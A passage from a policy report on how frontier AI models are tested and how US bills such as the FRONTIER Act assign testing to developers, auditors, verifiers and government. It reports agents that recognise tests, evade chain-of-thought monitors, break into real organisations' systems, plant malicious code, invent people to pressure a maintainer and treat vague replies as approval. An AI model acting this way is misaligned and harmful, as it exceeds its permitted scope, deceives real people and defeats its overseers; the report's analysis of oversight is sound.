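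Testers make plain mistakes too. An error in Zero Energy's router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI described this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise." The network also had no security team responding to the attack, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons.

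All of this made the task easier than a real break-in. But AISI noted that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results. The test is strong evidence that the models can get through a hardened network on their own, but only weak evidence of whether they could do it with defenders watching.

### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a car in a crash test, a frontier model can often detect that it is being evaluated, as *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out. If it behaves differently during the evaluation, the results are a poor guide to its behavior in deployment. In April 2026, AISI described an agent that worked out which institute was testing it and inferred the identity of a human operator, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

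*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether the model's aims match its developer's. The model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

A model can recognize a test without behaving differently, however, and some evidence suggests that recognition has only a small effect on behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a "compliance gap" of more than 1 percent, and another in which models' remarks about being tested had limited effect on what they did. These findings are reassuring about most models, but they don't help a regulator much with a particular one, because the regulator would have to establish that that model isn't among the exceptions.

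Testers usually learn whether a model has recognized a test by reading its chain of thought, the working text it produces before it answers. That method may be becoming less reliable. Forkast, a trade outlet, reports that when GPT-6 Astra had instructions to evade oversight, monitors reading only its chain of thought caught less than 11 percent of the behavior they were looking for, down from nearly 100 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the chain of thought never mentions the test, the model may not have recognized it, or may have recognized it and left that out.

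### Tests that reach real people

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. It left internet access on so the models could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but a human reviewer refused to do so. AISI found no resulting harm but conceded that several cases came close. The activity began on July 25. Nobody was monitoring the evaluation as it ran, and AISI noticed the activity on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged traffic through the anonymity network Tor.

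The test was partly at fault. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people online, because it hadn't thought this necessary.

Mythos 5 seems to have persuaded itself in places that its targets were fictional. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of the model's reasoning in the incident, includes a passage in which it took timestamps from 2026, which were correct, as a sign of a synthetic environment. The usual worry is that a model might behave better when it recognizes a test, but Mythos 5 may have behaved worse because it mistook the real world for one.

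The agents also affected one another. One left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. Runs that share accounts and notes are not independent, so the arithmetic for clean records would not apply to them.

Other testers had similar trouble that summer. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems after a configuration error left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). At Irregular, OpenAI models that had internet access by mistake broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI,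 Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The Hugging Face breach also began in an evaluation.

A law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities with safeguards off will cause more of these accidents unless it also requires the tests to be isolated. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lists what a developer's framework must cover, including model weight security and incident response, but it does not mention containing the tests. The Under Secretary of Commerce could add this by regulation, since the bill treats the list as a minimum. OpenAI has promised to recommend security controls to outside testers for higher-risk work, but these help only the testers who adopt them.

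AISI's own reforms would make a reasonable first draft of a rule requiring testers to justify internet access each time, monitor each run live with the power to block an action, and check that the task has a legitimate solution. The internet was off for Zero Energy, so testers can evidently run at least some demanding evaluations offline. AISI also notified GitHub, where most of the activity took place, and worked with it to alert affected users. A statute could require testers to do the same.

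### Simulating the dangerous behavior

Testers who cut a model's internet connection can't observe what it would do online, so AISI simulated the internet. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed models in hacking challenges where other language models generated the response to every command. The simulation included websites and the people on them, such as an open-source maintainer the agents could write to.

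The researchers tested whether the models would attempt a supply-chain attack by tampering with outside software that the target depends on. They had a language model write 100 scenarios based on the recent incidents. In each, earlier attempts at the challenge had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The instructions listed the parts of the network that the tested model was allowed to attack, which did not include the public internet. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

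GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. On the ten scenarios that caused the most trouble in early trials, GPT-6 Astra requested permission in 82 percent of runs. The automated reply was always to use its best judgment, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval.

When the researchers added one sentence to the instructions for those ten scenarios, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, attacks on outside targets fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This is encouraging for anyone who writes instructions for agents, but it also means a developer could improve its score considerably by choosing the instructions carefully. Officials would need to see the exact instructions before comparing two companies' results.

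The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out the behavior, so the 29.2 percent figure does not estimate how often GPT-6 Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. They also think OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of the behavior. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative because both faced the same kind of provocation, though the GPT-5.5 result comes from fewer scenarios. The true rates under these conditions may be higher than measured, since some runs used up their budget while the model was still trying to create a fake account.

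The main doubt is whether the models believed the simulation was real. GPT-6 Astra spotted a genuine bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to block bots. At other times it wrote that the maintainer was a real person. Souly and colleagues accept that awareness of the simulation may have driven some of the attacks, but still find the behavior concerning. They have had good reason for concern since July, because Mythos 5 had already done much the same thing to real people.

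### Writing the method into law

Congress could specify a test method in the statute or leave it to someone who can change it more easily. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, partly specifies one. According to Biometric Update, its Energy Department program would have to run red-teaming that "matches or exceeds" the techniques attackers are likely to use, along with independent assessments and blind evaluations where feasible. Developers would have to hand over model weights, code and training data on request, which would let testers examine much more than the finished product.

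The July U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act leaves nearly all the details of testing to others. A large developer would set its own risk thresholds and explain how it assesses its models against them. For the very largest developers, a private verifier would propose benchmarks and methods in its license application, along with a plan for keeping them current. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days of enactment, and would have to revoke the license of any verifier whose methods had become obsolete.

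The verifier would then judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. None of the tests described so far can settle that question. They can show that a model broke into a network 12 times out of 12, but someone still has to estimate how likely an attack is, how much damage it would do and what the model's benefits are worth, and two honest verifiers could disagree widely on those estimates.

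If a statute fixes the testing method, developers can't negotiate a weaker one, and everyone knows in advance what passing involves. But the method would quickly become outdated. In April 2026, AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulation of a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models had solved a much harder simulation. If Congress had written the April test into law, developers would now be paying to run a test that was little use for assessing their best models.

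Delegation avoids this but requires some trust in whoever chooses the tests, and a developer that sets its own thresholds has an obvious incentive to set them high. It is probably better for the statute to set the requirements that don't depend on the current state of the art, and for the regulator to choose the tasks and replace them as models solve them. Lawmakers could require testers to fix thresholds and scoring rules before they see results, run models with safeguards off as well as on, disclose the scaffolding and budget, give an error range, and isolate the test.

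The FRONTIER Act already requires some of this. Verifiers must report their methods and any limits on their work, and developers must publish the results of their risk assessments for each new model. The bill doesn't require verifiers or developers to state a margin of error or to count cheating in any particular way.

### What testing after release adds

Testers who examine a model before release may never see the product that customers use. In 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and kept testing it after release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

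CAISI first thought OpenAI's other defenses made the flaws useless to an attacker. Its testers later got past those defenses by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. The danger came from the combination of ordinary software, an AI agent and a website login, so a test of the model alone would have missed it.

Mass use also causes rare behavior that a limited sample misses. But developers will count those cases only if their monitoring catches them, and a model that has learned to avoid detection will look the same as one that has improved.

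METR raised this problem in its review of GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehavior was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and shared it. If a later model showed much less misbehavior, METR would worry that training had taught it to evade detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation could not check for this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A duty to retest a released model would therefore be much more useful if it came with access to the developer's monitoring records.

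## Who runs the tests

The tester chooses the tasks, the computing budget and how to count cheating, so the choice of tester can change the result. Existing US laws mostly leave testing to the developer. Other laws and proposals give part of the work to a government body, to a private auditor who checks whether the developer followed its own plan, or to a licensed verifier who judges whether the plan is good enough.

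### The developer tests itself

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave testing to large developers, which must follow their own published frameworks. A developer that quietly drops a test it promised to run can now face a penalty. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic wrote that these duties would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did, with monetary penalties for companies that broke their published commitments.

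Self-testing has practical advantages. The company's engineers know the model better than anyone else, can test it throughout training, and don't have to send weights or internal logs to an outsider. The public pays nothing, and the work can start before any regulator has hired staff.

The company also interprets the results. When METR counted cheating in three different ways, it got very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a developer could publish only the estimate that suited it. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act (July 2026) would forbid knowingly inaccurate statements or false impressions in a developer's report on a new model, but would excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that picked the most flattering of three defensible methods, and described it accurately, would probably not break any rule.

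Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. A framework that commits a company to "appropriate testing" is much easier to follow than one that commits it to 3,000 runs with safeguards off. To limit this, the FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year.

A developer's report would also have to state how much an outside party took part in assessing the model. A developer in the lowest tier could apparently report no outside involvement and still comply with the law.

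The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test any of their models that pose systemic risk, in addition to testing the models themselves. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception accounts for the shortage of evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help new ones get started.

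### Government testers

The main public tester in the United States is the Commerce Department's CAISI. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. In May 2026, the two companies renegotiated those agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. It focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

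A public tester doesn't depend on the developer's fees, and it can test competing companies' models under the same conditions. Its staff can hold security clearances, which Gottheimer considers a decisive advantage over private evaluators. It can also spend months on a test that no client has ordered, as the UK's AISI did with Zero Energy.

CAISI's legal position is weak because Congress has never established it by statute, and it sees unreleased models only because the companies agree to show them. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have written the center into law and authorized $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the same draft, but the Office of Rep.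 Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* lists no section on CAISI. The bill instead gives its powers to the new Under Secretary and to private verifiers.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law proposes a stronger CAISI and national rules that would codify the recent state laws and then displace them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A company that asks for a government evaluator may therefore also be asking to be freed from state regulation.

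A tester that takes no money from industry can still come under political pressure. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job running CAISI after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had given up Anthropic equity to take the position. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one, so a government that disqualifies them for it will have trouble hiring.

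The executive order of June 2, 2026, did little to strengthen the government's position. Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of access before release, but the final version allows "up to" 30, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Developers also get considerable influence over which models the program covers. David Sacks, an adviser who had lobbied against the earlier language, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying a release. He understood the order to apply only to models with a clear jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to each new version of an existing model.

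That reading would save the testers' time for the models that matter most. But someone has to decide which model is a jump before the government has tested it, and the developer, which has the most information, also has a reason to call its model incremental. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and other agencies are to develop classified benchmarks for flagging models with advanced hacking abilities. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder for a developer to train for them, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in them.

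All access under the order comes with confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms. Without these terms, companies would be unlikely to hand over an unreleased model, but the public may have to accept the results on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. The government could partly address this objection by publishing its methods and error ranges after a model's release, while keeping the dangerous details secret.

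AISI also depends on developers' consent, since no British statute gives it the right to test a model before release. It has still published more about its tests than a private evaluator with a paying client might. In its account of the July 2026 hacking runs, for example, it described its own errors.

Congress could require companies to provide access for testing. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would do so through the Department of Energy, and Gottheimer's bill through the National Security Agency. Either bill would stop a company from withdrawing when testing became inconvenient. The agency would still need skilled staff, enough computers, and some protection from officials who wanted a particular result.

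### Auditors who check the company against its plan

A compliance auditor checks whether a company did what it promised in its framework. Illinois will require such audits every year from 2028. The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

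The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed outside audit requirement. Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year, beginning one year after enactment or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the findings.

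The auditor would report whether the company substantially complied with its framework, explain any material deviation, and assess internal controls such as the authority of the senior staff responsible for safety. The report would also have to name the people who did the audit, explain how they handled conflicts of interest, and be signed by the lead auditor. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company would publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Under Secretary would also get the unredacted text. The Attorney General, who would have to enforce the law in court, appears to have a right only to the redacted version.

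An audit like this catches a company that skipped a promised test or overruled its safety staff without recording a reason. The evidence is mostly in logs, emails and interviews, so two competent auditors should usually reach similar conclusions. But the audit doesn't assess whether the plan itself is good, so a company can pass by following a bad one.

Suppose Cedar, the invented retailer with its own frontier model, promises in its framework that ten specialists will spend two weeks trying to get weapons advice past the model's filters. Cedar will release the model if fewer than 5 percent of their attempts succeed. The specialists do the work, and 3 percent of their attempts succeed. An auditor who checks the records will correctly report that Cedar followed its framework.

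Cedar would pass its audit even though a determined person could defeat its safeguards in an afternoon. A verifier would ask what a 3 percent success rate means once the public has the model. If each attempt to get past the safeguards has an independent 3 percent chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.97^100) of succeeding at least once.

An auditor might also have to record a deviation that makes the model no more dangerous, such as specialists ending a two-week test after twelve days because they had run out of ideas. A clean audit report certifies that the company followed its testing plan, but it gives readers very little information about the model's safety.

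### Verifiers who judge whether the plan is enough

Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organization (IVO) would answer the question about Cedar's safeguards. Only very large developers would have to hire an IVO, in addition to the yearly auditor. The IVO would assess the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. Its assessment would cover internal use as well as released models, including the months when Cedar's engineers use a model that customers haven't seen.

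| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Yearly compliance audit | Independent verification organization |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large and very large | Very large |
| Question | Did the company substantially comply with its own framework? | Do the company's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough that the model's benefits outweigh it? |
| Qualification | Demonstrated competence, no license | License from the Under Secretary |
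| Access | Materials, records, personnel and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | The same kinds of access, on request, for assessment and continuing monitoring |
| Limits the developer may set | Security rules, including limits on note-taking and review on company premises only | Reasonable rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
| First recipient of the report | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
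| Payment rule in the bill | No payment that depends on the results | None in the bill itself; left to conflict-of-interest regulations |

An applicant for a license would submit its proposed methods, its procedure for prescribing fixes, its staff's qualifications and the names of any subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. Expert panels on particular dangers could advise on granting and revoking licenses. For example, a verifier could hire a specialist firm to test for biological risks, but would remain responsible for that firm's work. The firm would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest and confidentiality rules as the verifier.

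If a developer withholds a log or a system in a way that materially limits the verifier's work, the verifier must describe the limitation in its report. The government and the company receive that report at the same time, so the company can't negotiate over the final version before officials see it. A developer that refused access would also risk a civil penalty. The yearly auditor has weaker protection, because the bill allows the company to restrict note-taking and copying, and the auditor only has to describe the nature of the information it reviewed.

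The public would see a redacted copy of each verification report within 30 days. If an official thought the company had removed too much, the Under Secretary would review the redactions and could read the full text privately. Journalists and researchers could not get the redacted text through public-records requests, because the bill exempts the reports and supporting materials that verifiers and companies give the Under Secretary.

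#### Losing a license

Revocation is the main way to discipline a verifier. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license after finding, for example, that the verifier's plan was misleading, that the verifier had seriously departed from it, or that a change in the verifier's circumstances had compromised its independence. A verifier would also lose its license if a model it had verified failed to reach an acceptable level of risk reduction, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to carry out the fix.

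This defense rewards verifiers for reporting weaknesses, so it could also encourage them to report every one, however minor. A cautious firm might list forty weaknesses in each report so that, whatever went wrong, it could show it had given a warning. The defense discourages vague warnings because it applies only if the recommended fix was adequate, but officials would still need to notice which of the forty weaknesses mattered.

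Victims would have little power to discipline a verifier, because the act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk unless willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The plaintiff would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. A verifier that had acted consistently with its obligations and the regulations could not, as a matter of law, be found to have committed willful misconduct.

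Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verification model, says the model will create a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes." Because of the immunity, that accountability depends heavily on the Under Secretary. The immunity has a practical reason, since a firm with revenue in the tens of millions could not pay a billion-dollar judgment, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Congress could keep more of the deterrent by capping a verifier's liability at a multiple of its fees instead of removing nearly all of it.

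#### Whether there will be enough verifiers

Fathom's strongest point is that the act sets a fixed public standard, the adequate reduction of catastrophic risk, and lets competing organizations improve how they test for it. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of supporters' statements from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation likewise argues that this makes the law adaptable, unlike static rules. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thinks outside evaluation could build capacity quickly and give the government insight into how developers use their own models.

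Verifiers can compete only if there are several of them, however, and developers would not have to hire one until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier with capacity for a client. If the act became law on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by December 28, 2027. If the first such license followed on March 31, 2028, developers would have until March 31, 2029, to hire a verifier. The first report could arrive as late as the end of September 2029, more than two years after enactment.

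The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supports the bill but has asked the bill's sponsors to ensure that federal law doesn't displace state laws before their federal replacements are ready. It also wants clearer auditing provisions. A two-year delay would be long even if the states' rules stayed in place, because the models under review in 2029 may have little in common with those that prompted the bill.

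The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report each year on the market for verifiers. It would count the licensed organizations, evaluate their independence from the industry, estimate whether they could meet demand, and look for barriers that kept new firms out. On the timetable above, its first report would be due by July 1, 2028, three months after the first license. The office could warn Congress of a shortage by then, but it would be too early to judge the quality of the verifiers' work.

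A shortage would also make licenses harder to revoke. If only two firms held licenses and one did poor work, revoking its license would leave its clients with one firm to choose from, and perhaps a long wait. An Under Secretary might tolerate mediocre assessments to avoid having none. Congress could at least see the problem developing in the yearly market report.

In the session that began in 2025, California legislators considered licensed verification in SB 813 and a state registry of AI auditors in AB 1405. A registry is much easier to set up than a licensing system because officials can record an auditor's name and history without judging whether its methods work. However, a company choosing from the list learns only that the auditor has signed up.

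### Who pays and who chooses

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require frontier developers to hire independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to examine the companies and their models periodically, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. The framework behind the draft would cover companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

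The payment rule in Anthropic's draft is nearly the same as the one in the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, though it attracted attention. The larger difference is that Anthropic's draft has no licensing. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Even so, CNA reports that he called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done.

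The self-certification in the draft also fell short of what Anthropic had publicly asked for. *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of each frontier developer's evaluations and risk reports. It also calls for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and sufficient access to models.

Anthropic promised to revise its leaked AI safety bill after days of criticism from AI safety advocates, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). On October 18, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would prepare proposals on requirements for evaluators, including measures to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

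A ban on making an evaluator's pay depend on its results prevents only the crudest form of bribery. A developer can still pay this year's evaluator in full for a critical report and hire a different one next year, and the evaluator knows this when it writes the report. A rule against financial interests may also fail to cover an evaluator that hopes to sell the developer other services.

Licensing sets a minimum standard, but the firms that meet it still have the same incentive to be lenient. Suppose a licensed verifier has three clients, each paying $20 million a year, and expects a harsh report to create a 50 percent chance of losing one of them. The expected cost of writing that report is $10 million a year. A lenient report puts all $60 million at risk, but only if the Under Secretary discovers the leniency and revokes the license. Leniency is more profitable unless the chance of that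 exceeds one in six.

Professional pride and reputation would make many evaluators behave better than this calculation suggests, but it still shows why checking matters. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order further assessments to reproduce or validate earlier findings, and the wording appears broad enough to allow a different licensed verifier to do them. If officials had one assessment in five repeated, and the second verifier reliably caught a lenient first report, leniency would no longer be profitable under these assumptions. This too depends on the size of the market, because few verifiers may be free of ties to the company.

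Trahan's November revision would go further by guaranteeing evaluators access and having the government assign them to developers. The July text already requires companies to give a licensed verifier access, so assignment is the bigger change. It would prevent companies from rewarding a lenient evaluator with another contract or dropping one that reports problems.

An experiment in another field provides good evidence for this idea. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent others to repeat some measurements. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant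 met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their emissions.

The researchers changed several things at once, so their result doesn't show that assignment alone would be enough. They could also check a result by measuring a chimney's emissions again, whereas nobody has an equally easy way to recheck a judgment that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Finally, they had hundreds of factories to work with, while the FRONTIER Act's top tier would probably contain a handful of companies.

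The main argument against assignment is that officials can misuse it. Officials who disliked a company could assign it a slow or hostile evaluator and give a competitor an easy one. The administration has been in open conflict with Anthropic and, according to CNA, forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's draft reflects more fear of rules aimed at Anthropic than concern about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone.

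A lottery among the licensed organizations would remove most of the discretion in choosing an evaluator. The developer could object if the evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked adequate security, and officials would have to publish their reasons for accepting the objection. Companies could pay a standard fee into a common fund, so that the evaluator's income would not depend on any one client and taxpayers would not have to pay. A fixed term of several years would give the evaluator time to learn a company's systems.

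Assigning licensed verifiers to developers by lottery would do little good if the verifiers differed in skill, because the quality of oversight would then depend on luck. Until there are enough verifiers, it may be better to let developers choose their own and have officials repeat a sample of the assessments.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic describes the arrangement as "employee-like access" for a team from METR.

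Embedding an evaluator in the company would help with METR's worry that a model may seem better behaved only because it has learned to avoid detection. The evaluator can read the monitoring records, see how engineers use unreleased models, and ask why an alert never reached the safety team. They can also notice a risky change between two releases, when no report is due.

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can stay only as long as the company lets them. Anthropic and OpenAI can choose evaluators they like and set the terms of access. People who spend months working beside a company's staff may start to share the staff's assumptions, and they may hesitate to publish something that would end their access. Bank regulators have long worried about the same effect on examiners who work at one bank for years.

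Lawmakers could reduce the first risk by giving embedded evaluators the access rights that the FRONTIER Act proposes for verifiers, and by requiring a company to notify the regulator before restricting their access or ending the arrangement. Rotating some of the team each year would help with the second risk, but the team would lose people who had just learned where to look.

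## What happens when a model fails a test

California's SB 53 does not stop a developer from releasing a model that has done badly on a safety test. A large developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by release day, and its framework has to explain how it uses such results in deciding whether to release a model. If the framework rules out releasing a model above a certain level of risk, the developer must comply, but it sets that level itself and can change it. Under the July U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, which has similar duties, a developer could apparently raise the level, release the model, and publish its justification for the change up to 30 days later.

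Other texts would attach heavier consequences to a bad result.

| What the law would require | Example | Can the developer release the model after a bad result? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the result | California SB 53 (in force) | Yes, unless its own framework rules it out |
| Explain publicly how it responded | OpenAI's blueprint (company proposal, June 2026) | Yes |
| Make the corrections that officials order | FRONTIER Act revision (summary only, November 2026) | Depends on the order |
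| Take part in a government test first | OpenAI's blueprint; Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill, September 2025) | Yes |
| Get past a government veto | Senate draft (no published text, September 2026) | Not if the government blocks it |

### Publishing, explaining and correcting

Publishing test results works when readers can act on them. Hospitals and banks may refuse to buy a model with a poor report, and insurers may charge its developer more. These reactions are weaker for catastrophic risk, because most victims of a biological attack would not be the developer's customers. A company that wants a good programming assistant loses little by buying one that could also help someone build a weapon.

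A slightly stronger rule would require developers to explain their decisions. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law proposed that developers publish the government's findings about a model along with their response. An executive who has to defend a release in public may hesitate before overruling the safety staff, and the explanation could later be evidence of what the company knew. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an annotated copy of the blueprint, Khan (2026) warns that developers would write their own transparency reports and could redact almost anything. She recommends that they also file an unredacted version with a regulator, and that someone be assigned to settle disputes over redactions.

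Officials could instead order the developer to fix a specific fault. Cedar's specialists got weapons advice past its filters in 3 percent of attempts. A corrective order might require Cedar to cut that rate to 0.1 percent within 30 days but let it keep selling the model in the meantime.

The July FRONTIER bill leaves such corrections mostly to private verifiers, who would prescribe fixes and check whether the developer had made them. A developer that refused would get a critical report, but the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no order that officials could issue before the risk became imminent. The bill directs the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action," but that phrase appears among the rules for verifiers, and it is unclear whether those rules would bind a developer. Fathom, which supports the bill, asked for more ways to make companies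 close gaps early.

Trahan's November revision, still only a summary, would add corrective orders. The bill text will need to specify how serious a fault must be before officials can act and whether a company can keep selling the model while it appeals.

### Waiting for a test

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the center had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. If it missed a statutory deadline, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

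Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Suppose CAISI has one team, a full evaluation takes 25 days, and the deadline is 30. If three companies submit models on the same day, the team finishes the first, has five days for the second, and doesn't start the third before the deadline. A developer that expected a bad result could wait to submit its model until a competitor had submitted one. Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations, or giving it a limited extension when it runs late.

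Gottheimer's American AI Security Act has a similar exception. According to MeriTalk, a developer would generally have to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before releasing a model, which makes the review close to an approval. But the developer could release the model if the government didn't finish the review in time.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill in the U.S. Congress, would bar developers from releasing a model unless they took part in the Energy Department's testing program and handed over the materials the department requested. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found and develop recommendations for containing them. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could still release the model after an alarming report.

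The wording doesn't clearly require the tests to finish before a release, since a company might count as participating from the day it enrolls. But the department has no deadline for its tests, and it could delay a release for months by continuing to request data. The ban applies only when a developer gives someone outside the company access, so a developer could keep using a model internally.

The lack of a pass mark fits the bill's stated purpose of giving Congress empirical data for deciding later how to regulate AI. The department would develop options for that regulation, including nationalization if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

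### Blocking a release

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a draft bill that would let officials block the release of certain models they judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the draft, based on four unnamed sources. A company could contest the decision in federal court. The draft would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.

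Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were running the talks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts on testing. Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 to 44 from January, according to Lau and colleagues, so Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee.

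Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which Khan contrasts with OpenAI's, follows the example of aviation regulation and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. A power to block is weaker than a requirement to get approval before release, because the model goes on sale if officials do nothing.

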